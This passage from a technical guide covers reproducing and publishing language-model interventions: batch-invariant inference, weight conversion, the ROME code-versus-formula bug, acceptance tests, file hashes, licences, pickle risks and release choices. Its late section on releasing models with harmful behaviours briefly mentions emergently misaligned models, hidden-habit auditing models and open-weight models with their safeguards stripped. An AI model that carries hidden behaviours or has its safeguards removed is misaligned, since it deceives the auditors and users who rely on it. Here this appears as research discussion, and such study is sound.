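The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the modes give identical scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also passed them all with one attention program, but with another, the scores from generating a text matched those from processing the same text as a prompt in only 3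 of 384 comparisons. On Gemma-3-4B, both modes had mismatches in every kind of test. Even when only the batch changed, one configuration of vLLM's mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons.

Interpretability researchers often generate a text with a model, then run the model over the finished text to record activations. The recorded activations may not exactly match those that produced the text.

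Qin and colleagues built their own system, which passed every test, including those on Gemma. It was about as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode when most of the work was generating text, but it was slower than both programs' default modes.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown by keeping the faster GPU programs and fixing only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Its system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. The paper also shows that, under standard settings, a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in an ordinary benchmark.

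A researcher who runs experiments in plain PyTorch can control the shapes of her batches, which adds less overhead than full batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is unnecessary if the system does this. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch shape and reports an overhead of 0.5% to 0.8% over ordinary padded batches in PyTorch. She can do something similar by always using the same number of prompts, padded to the same length, and recording both numbers.

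Neither approach makes different GPUs produce identical results. Cooper and colleagues get closer by fixing the order of addition in all the linear layers and using only arithmetic that every GPU must carry out in the same way. The linear layers then produced identical bits on all three GPUs, but attention and other parts could still differ. All these systems ran unmodified models. A hook that removes a direction adds its own matrix multiplication, and nobody has checked whether that multiplication is also batch-invariant.

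### What conversion changes

Some differences come from the software that loads the model and can be much larger than rounding errors. For example, TransformerLens rewrote model weights by default before version 3 (April 2026). *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists the four steps of this rewriting as of version 2.16.1.

| Step | Effect on the weights | Consequence for an intervention |
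|---|---|---|
| Fold layer normalisation | The next layer's weights absorb a learned scale and shift | The same added vector has a different effect |
| Centre the writing weights | Each component's output has an average of zero | Zeroing one dimension removes a different amount |
| Centre the output matrix | All next-token scores move by the same amount | Raw scores no longer match the published model's |
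| Fold value biases | A constant moves from the heads to the layer's output bias | Zeroing a head no longer removes the constant |

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters a component, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The converted model builds γ and β into the component's weights W and bias b, which become W·diag(γ) and b + Wβ, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The component's output stays the same, but the same change to its input can have a different effect. If an entry has a scale of 2 and the component multiplies it by w, adding 1 to that entry of the component's input changes the result by w in the published model and by 2w in the converted model, where the scale is part of the weight.

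Centring the output matrix can make a correct copy look wrong, because it changes the scores but not the probabilities. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for " Madrid", 3 for " Rome" and 1 for " Paris", centring would change the scores to 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities would remain about 87%, 12% and 2%, and " Madrid" would still lead " Rome" by 2. TransformerLens includes a warning that a converted model's scores will not match Hugging Face's. Tests should therefore compare probabilities or score differences.

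In GPT-2, the value biases add a constant to each attention head's output, whatever the prompt. Zeroing a head in the published model removes this constant, but zeroing it in the converted model does not, because there the constant is part of the layer's bias.

If a converted copy behaves differently from the original, a researcher can use version 3 to load the model with the old component names but without processing the weights. If the difference disappears, the conversion caused it. Otherwise, the cause is probably in how the software runs the model.

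### Hidden attention weights and a changed output format

Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process text in blocks and never store the full table of attention weights, so a researcher can't read or change them. To do that, she has to switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which stores the table. The two implementations can round differently, so she should use eager attention for both the base model and the intervened model when comparing them. If the fast implementation never calls the module a hook is attached to, the hook never runs, and the intervened model gives the base model's output.

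Library updates can redirect an intervention without an error. Until version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple, a Python list of fixed length, with the activations as its first item. Since then they have returned the activations directly. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Consider a hook with this line:

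```
output[0][:, 3] = 0
```

Under the old format, `output[0]` contains the activations for all prompts, and the line zeroes the whole vector at token index 3 in each one. Under the new format, `output[0]` contains only the first prompt's activations, arranged by token and dimension. The line still runs without error, but it zeroes dimension 3 at every token of that prompt and leaves the other prompts unchanged.

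### How nnterp standardises and tests access

nnterp, which Dumas built on top of NNsight, deals with this problem. It keeps Hugging Face's implementation of each model but gives the parts common names. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, and nnterp calls both `layers`. A researcher reads or changes the output of layer 5 with `model.layers_output[5]`, which refers to the activations whether or not the layer returns a tuple. The library covers more than 50 model variants, and users can add a custom model by listing its component names.

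Each time someone loads a model, nnterp checks that

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- the attention weights for each token add up to 1, if the user has asked for access to them
- an intervention changes the model's output
- skipping a layer doesn't let later tokens influence earlier ones.

These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. Users can also run the full test suite on their own models.

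Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. Access to attention weights is the most fragile part, because it relies on variable names inside Hugging Face's code. The tests also don't check the details of a particular experiment. An intervention on "of" instead of "Spain", or one that applies a multiplier twice, would change the output and still pass. Catching those errors requires reference values from the original team.

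### When the code departs from the equations

A copy can match the original perfectly and still differ from what the paper describes. This happened with ROME, the method that edits a fact by adding uaᵀ to one matrix. In the published formula, the same key k, averaged over prompts with random text in front, appears throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code used k in some places and k°, the key for the prompt on its own, in others:

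| | a | u |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | C⁻¹k | (t − Wk) / (aᵀk) |
| Released code | C⁻¹k | (t − Wk°) / (aᵀk°) |

If k and k° are similar, this makes little difference. If aᵀk° is close to zero, the division makes the update very large. In the earlier four-dimensional example, k was (1, 2), C was the identity, and u was (−0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4). If k° is (0.1, 0.05), then aᵀk° is 0.2 instead of 5, and the code produces u = (−0.25, 4.75, −0.75, 4.25), which is about nine times as long as the original u. The edited matrix still gives exactly the intended output, (0, 1, 0, 1), for the prompt on its own, but it gives (0.75, 22.75, −3.75, 24.25) for the averaged key.

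The error affected later research. ROME sometimes changed a fact but left the model unable to do anything else, and some edited models repeated a single word. In January 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta et al.) called these failures "a fundamental limitation of ROME". Two months later, *Rebuilding ROME* showed that the failures disappeared once the code used the same key throughout.

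The next table compares the two versions on 5,000 edits. The score combines whether the edit worked, whether it carried over to rewordings, and whether related facts stayed the same.

| | Released code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, each edit on a fresh model | 89.32 | 92.22 |
| GPT-J, all edits in sequence on one model | 57.53 | 80.20 |
| GPT-2 XL, each edit on a fresh model | 89.35 | 89.18 |

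Someone who checked only separate edits to GPT-2 XL would have had no reason to suspect the code. Rerunning the code would only have reproduced the collapses. ROME's formula guarantees that the edited matrix multiplied by k equals t. Testing this directly, which can be done on a single edit, would have found the error. A team whose method has such a guarantee should test it.

Even with the correction, Gupta and colleagues saw the model get worse over thousands of edits. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also prevented collapse by using the averaged key consistently, but the edits that had caused it then often failed when tested with the prompt alone. With one of the random texts in front of the test prompt, 91% to 100% of these edits succeeded, depending on the model. The corrected method's success rate therefore depends on the exact test prompts.

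### A test to ship with the model

The original team can save recipients most of this investigation by including a short acceptance test to run before using the model. For the GPT-2 example, which zeroes three dimensions at "Spain", the test could contain the following.

| Part | GPT-2 example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | The five token numbers of "The capital of Spain is", in a batch of one | A different tokenizer or template |
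| Base model's reference outputs | Log-probabilities of " Madrid" and " Rome" without the intervention | Wrong weights or number format |
| Intervention that should change nothing | Replace dimensions 10 to 12 with their own values | The hook or wrapper has a side effect |
| Intervened model's reference outputs | The same log-probabilities with the three dimensions set to zero | Wrong site, wrong source value, or a hook that never runs |
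| Headline metric | Score of " Madrid" minus score of " Rome", with its spread over runs | A different calculation, if all the other parts pass |

Recipients should run the parts in this order, because an error in an early part makes the later ones hard to interpret.

The inputs should be token IDs because the same text doesn't always produce the same tokens. For example, the prompt template for Llama 3.2 normally inserts a date. Cooper and colleagues found that when an evaluation ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone could make as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. They kept the date constant in their experiments. The team should still include the text so that recipients can check that their tokenizer produces the same IDs.

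Replacing an activation with itself should give exactly the base model's output, provided that both runs use the same machine, batch and attention implementation. So should adding a vector with α = 0 or swapping a subspace between two copies of one prompt. These checks must use the same hook as the real intervention. A hook that never runs would also pass them, because it leaves the output unchanged, so the test also needs reference outputs from the intervened model.

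A comparison with reference outputs from another machine needs a tolerance for rounding differences. The team can measure these differences by running both models with several batch sizes and, if possible, on a second type of GPU. The tolerance should be larger than the biggest difference but much smaller than the effect of the intervention. If rounding changes a score difference by up to 0.2 and the intervention changes it by 3, a tolerance of 0.3 is reasonable. If the intervention changes it by only 0.25, no tolerance can separate the two effects, and the team should repeat the experiment in float32. To check the test itself, they should also move the intervention one token to the left and run the test again. If it still passes, the tolerance is too loose or the chosen outputs are insensitive to the intervention's position.

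Some models need a looser tolerance. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, so a tiny rounding difference can change which MLPs a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, one such model, errors in the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision.

Wu ran a small version of such a test by checking that NNsight and pyvene read the same attention weights in GPT-2. The weights matched under PyTorch's `allclose` function, which by default accepts a difference of up to 10⁻⁸ plus 10⁻⁵ times the reference value. For an attention weight of 0.5, that is about 0.000005, or roughly 80 rounding steps in float32. In bfloat16, a single step at 0.5 is about 0.004, so a copy that differed by one step would fail the same test. Teams that use `allclose` should therefore set the tolerance themselves.

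Wu's comparison shows that the two backends read the same values, but it doesn't change any of them. His next example runs an interchange through NNsight without comparing the result with pyvene's. Running the same interchange in both and comparing the final scores would test an intervened model. Elsewhere in the tutorial, he uses the stricter `torch.equal`, which requires identical numbers, to check that listing two subspaces in a different order makes no difference. Requiring identical numbers is appropriate there because both runs use the same model on the same machine.

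The runs behind the headline metric should vary whatever a recipient is likely to change. This includes the batch size and GPU for a score from a single pass, and also the random seed for generated text. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using float32 for a single greedy run or reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars. Even an average can vary between set-ups. For the DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in bfloat16, the standard deviation of the average across set-ups was 1.7 percentage points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 with 64. If a team reports 60% accuracy with a spread of 2 points, a recipient has reason to look for a fault after getting 50%, but not after getting 59%.

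## Access, licences, security and long-term availability

A recipient needs the base model to run an acceptance test. Llama-2-7b-chat, the base for the honesty vectors, is gated, so people must accept Meta's terms before downloading it. The owner of a base model can also change its licence, replace its files under the same name, or withdraw it.

### A base model that disappeared

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, became the base for many adapters and other add-ons. Runway, the company that hosted it on Hugging Face, deleted it at the end of August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. Stanford researchers had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit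 imagery. One of them, David Thiel, called for withdrawing models that could still produce images of child abuse.

The deletion affected people who already had the weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, can load a model from a single file, but it took the settings for this type of model from Runway's repository. In a post on 30 August, dn6 explained that automatic loading would now work only if the user's computer had a saved copy of that repository. Everyone else had to name another repository with suitable settings. A researcher with a complete set of modified weights on her own disk could therefore find that her usual loading code failed.

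The deletion of Runway's Stable Diffusion v1.5 also broke add-ons. On the page of a ControlNet, an extra network that steers image generation, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users that the base model was gone. A month after the deletion, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed new loading code for ByteDance's Hyper-SD in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*. In July 2025, aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to Runway's model because the page with the licence agreement returned an error. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and suggested a copy "with the same content".

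That copy came from a community account, SD v1.5, whose page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025. ZXC172 uploaded another to *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. These copies let most people continue working, but they existed only because volunteers had kept the files and the licence allowed redistribution. To check whether a copy is identical to the original, a researcher also needs a record of the original's contents.

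### Identifying the exact files

Loading a model by its commit hash, which programmers call pinning, gives everyone the same files for as long as the repository exists, whereas the files loaded by name alone can change. On 8 March 2023, the owner of an early LLaMA-7B repository removed a "previous, unreliable conversion" of the weights and uploaded a new one, according to the commit history preserved in a copy of the repository, *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023). Two people who loaded the model by name a few days apart could have received different base models.

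A commit hash also doesn't guarantee that the files match their label. Pythia-2.8B comes in a standard version and a "deduped" version, trained on data with duplicate texts removed. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a widely mirrored revision of the standard model contained the deduped model's weights. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally. Someone who pinned both versions to study the effect of duplicates would have compared the deduped model with itself.

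The team found the problem by computing a content hash for every weight file. A content hash, such as SHA-256, is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and two different files almost never have the same one. The team required that no two training steps of a model have the same hash.

Content hashes also let a recipient check a copy from another site, but even a harmless change to a file changes its hash. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark whose release includes 441 trained networks, removed optimiser states and identifying details from its files before publication. The weights stayed the same but the hashes changed, so the team published a list that matches each old hash to its new one. Converting weights to another file format also changes the hash.

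A team should record revision hashes before it needs them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives full revision hashes for its 16-bit models but couldn't verify that a four-bit model came from the same revision as its 16-bit counterpart, so it couldn't attribute differences between the two to the number format alone.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't preserve it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) leaves the large weights out of its release and identifies them by revision and SHA-256 hash. If the source repositories disappeared, a reader could recognise the right files but would have nowhere to get them. A persistent identifier, such as a DOI (digital object identifier), leads to a record that the publisher can update when files move. A citation therefore doesn't depend on one web address, but someone still has to store the files. If the licence permits redistribution, it is safest to deposit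 the base model in an archive with the delta, which adds only about 500 MB for the smallest GPT-2.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In 2023, two teams released deltas because of a licence, not to save space. Meta had given researchers access to LLaMA on request, for non-commercial use only. Stanford researchers fine-tuned it to make Alpaca, and LMSYS did the same to make Vicuna. Neither team could freely publish the result, because the tuned weights would have given everyone a modified copy of LLaMA. They instead published the difference

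Δ = W′ − W,

where W is the original weights and W′ the tuned ones. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add Δ to it and obtain the tuned model.

Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so this kind of delta is as large as the model, about 13.5 GB for the 7-billion-parameter version in 16-bit precision. The LLaMA adapter file in Eterna2's *alpaca-lora-7b* is 16.8 MB, about 800 times smaller.

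The deltas complied with the licence, but anyone who could get LLaMA could use them, and other people soon uploaded LLaMA. One such copy, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, repeats the non-commercial licence, and the uploader offers to delete the files if they break any policy. A recipient who uses a copy of unclear origin may also be applying the delta to the wrong base weights W.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) allowed people to distribute modified models if they included a copy of the agreement and an attribution notice. The Vicuna team could therefore release version 1.5, which it built on Llama 2, as full weights.

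### What current licences require

Licences for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now range from detailed contracts to standard software licences. The table summarises Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), its successor for Llama 4, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before version 4. The last column is for Apache 2.0, a common software licence that covers Gemma 4, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), and the model Meta released in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

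| What someone who shares a modified model must do | Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include notices | A "Notice" file with Meta's copyright line | A "Notice" file, plus a prominent notice in each modified file | Keep existing notices and mark modified files |
| Credit the developer | Display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" | No | No |
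| Restrict how others use it | Follow Meta's use policy | Include Google's restrictions in an enforceable agreement | No |
| Delete files if the developer ends the licence for a breach | Yes | Yes, including modified models | No such clause |

A team has to check the licence for the exact version, because terms change within a model family. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta extended the naming rule in version 3.1 to models trained on Llama's outputs. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to that family's multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. These recipients could have the right to use a delta but not the base model it modifies.

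These terms leave it unclear whether a small delta counts as a modified model. Google's definition includes "modifications to Gemma" and "works based on Gemma", with no exception for small files, so it could cover a steering vector. Including the licence and notices is the safe choice and adds only a few kilobytes.

Learned components often have their own licence. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) combines sparse autoencoder features licensed under Apache 2.0 with a version of Stable Diffusion licensed under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which restricts some uses. Anyone who uses the two together has to follow both licences. The licence listed on the hub can also be misleading. The full-weight honest Llama-2 from likenneth is listed under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, although the model is a modified Llama 2. The repository's file list shows no separate copy of Meta's agreement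 and no "Notice" file.

### How the hub records a model's origins

A model card on Hugging Face begins with a block of metadata. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name the parent model there, in the `base_model` field. The hub infers the model's relation to its parent ("adapter", "merge", "quantized" or "finetune"), or the uploader can set it by hand. The examples give the parent's name but no revision, so the link alone doesn't identify the exact version of the parent.

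None of the four relations describes an activation intervention. "Finetune" is the closest for weights with the intervention baked in, but it implies that someone trained them. "Adapter" is the closest for the 14 honesty vectors, but people will probably expect a LoRA file that standard software can load. A team can add its own tag, such as "activation-intervention", and put the site and revision in the card's text. People will find the model through this tag only if they know to search for it.

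Many teams leave even the standard fields blank. A pyvene package from 2024, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervention_sharing_test*, has a configuration and two files of numbers but no model card, and its page lists no base model or licence. The hub labels it a Transformers model, perhaps because an old rule applied that label to any repository with a `config.json`. Hugging Face dropped the rule for repositories created after August 2024.

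Automatic tools can add some of the missing information. *Librarian Bot* proposed a `base_model` entry for an Alpaca adapter after reading the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file. This wouldn't work for a pyvene package, whose configuration doesn't name its base model.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About 67% had a model card, with a median length of 2,073 characters. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests automatic generation. Someone reproducing an intervention would need to know how the modified model differs from its parent, but derived models tend to have less documentation.

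Laufer and colleagues also compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links. In 14.98% of them, or about 48,000, the derived model had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Gemma's licence, for example, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's use restrictions. They didn't determine how many of these changes broke the parent's terms, and they counted only links that uploaders had recorded.

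In a sample of 317,133 language models, over half of the entries for licence and method of modification were empty. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With these predictions, they could trace how each model came from its parent in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. The share of licence sequences with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the recorded models had already provided a fair estimate of how common such conflicts are.

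The added chains are partly guesses, and the method can't identify activation interventions. Ajibode and colleagues use seven categories, from fine-tuning to pruning, all of which concern weights or training. The classifier always assigns one of the seven, so it would mislabel baked-in honesty vectors.

### Files that can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to functions on the recipient's computer. Python makes these calls as it loads the file, so a malicious file can delete data or copy passwords before the recipient runs the model.

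The safetensors format removes this risk by leaving out instructions. Each file has a header that gives the name, shape and number format of each array, followed by the numbers. For existing pickle files, the alternative is restricted loading. PyTorch's `torch.load` has a `weights_only` setting that permits only a short list of types and functions and stops if the file uses anything else. The setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6. A researcher who installs an older version to match a specification should turn it on herself and has to trust that version to enforce it properly.

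pyvene's `.bin` files are pickles, and the hub flags them as such. For both files in the 2024 package, it lists four imports: two types of number storage, a function that rebuilds an array, and an ordered dictionary. An ordinary file of numbers needs all of these, and the hub also marks both files "Safe". The pickle flag therefore refers to the format and doesn't mean that the scan found anything harmful. But the result applies only to the scanned version, and this repository has had 39 commits. A recipient should pin the commit and use restricted loading.

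The pyvene developers could avoid the problem by saving these numbers as safetensors. Until then, a team can publish a safetensors copy alongside the `.bin` files. Hugging Face has a bot that proposes such copies, and it made one for baffo32's LLaMA repository.

Safetensors doesn't protect against custom model code. To load the full-weight honest Llama-2, a user has to let the Transformers library run the repository's own Python files by turning on `trust_remote_code`, which is normally off. In a tool that Thinking Machines documents, however, a blank setting takes its value from an environment variable on the user's computer, and is off only if that variable doesn't exist. A user could therefore have enabled custom code months earlier and forgotten. Users should read the code, pin the commit they have read, and run it on a machine or in a container with no passwords or private data. The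 pyvene version of the honesty intervention doesn't need custom code from the repository, which is another reason to prefer the delta.

### Releasing models with harmful properties

The main argument for releasing models with harmful behaviours, such as those from AuditBench and the emergent-misalignment work, is that other researchers can check whether the models behave as reported. They can also test new detection methods on the same models, whereas retrained versions may differ.

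The main argument against release is that some people will use the models to cause harm, and that the developers can't take them back. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes one such case. Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people after 404 Media had reported on their use for nonconsensual pornography. Users then organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Volunteers had also kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 available after Runway removed it. Safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum called the removal a "major triumph", but the community copy was still popular more than a year later. Before publication, teams should therefore decide whether to release a model, and assume that release is permanent.

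Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what people can already do. According to *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), open-weight models with their safeguards removed appear within days of major releases. This weakens the case for withholding a model that merely flatters its users or hides a harmless habit, but it does much less to justify releasing one that has learned dangerous skills or information the public variants lack.

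Withholding only the weights may also achieve little. Haseeb and Tahir recreated emergent misalignment from the published datasets, so a team worried about the misaligned model would have had to withhold the data as well. In many experiments, it is better to plant a harmless behaviour that presents the same scientific problem, such as a secret habit that auditors can practise finding.

### Choosing how to give access

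| Form of release | What others can do | What limits misuse | What can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Run, change and retrain the model | Only the licence | Deletion, if nobody has kept a copy |
| Gated | The same, after approval | Checks on who gets the files | The owner stops approving requests |
| Delta only | The same, with the right base model | Any restrictions on the base | Loss of the base |
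| Remote | Run the operations the service allows | The service can monitor and refuse requests | The service stops hosting the model |

Gating helps most when only a small, known group needs the files, such as a group of auditors. It only controls the first download, since anyone with the files can pass them on. Some teams gate models informally by sharing them on request. For example, *DUEL* (2026) evaluates some models that weren't on any public hub and came from the people who had trained them. This works only as long as those people respond to requests and still have the files.

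Remote access gives the most control because the weights never leave the server, but its record for long-term availability is poor. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used 15 hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and ten were gone by 17 August. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a commercial model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. It points out that, unlike with a software library, users can't keep an old copy.

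Those figures are for commercial services. Relying on the research service NDIF is less risky if the model's weights are public, because a researcher can load the same revision elsewhere if NDIF drops it. A harmful model that exists only on one server has no such backup, so its owner would have to promise to keep it running for a stated period and to give a sealed copy to another institution.

For an ordinary intervention, sharing a delta is usually enough. The course guide *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommends publishing an adapter by default, with the exact base revision and chat template, and publishing merged weights only if the base model's licence allows it. The same advice suits a steering vector or a pyvene package. If the licence allows redistribution of the base model, the team should keep its own copy, since neither the hub nor the developer has promised to keep one.
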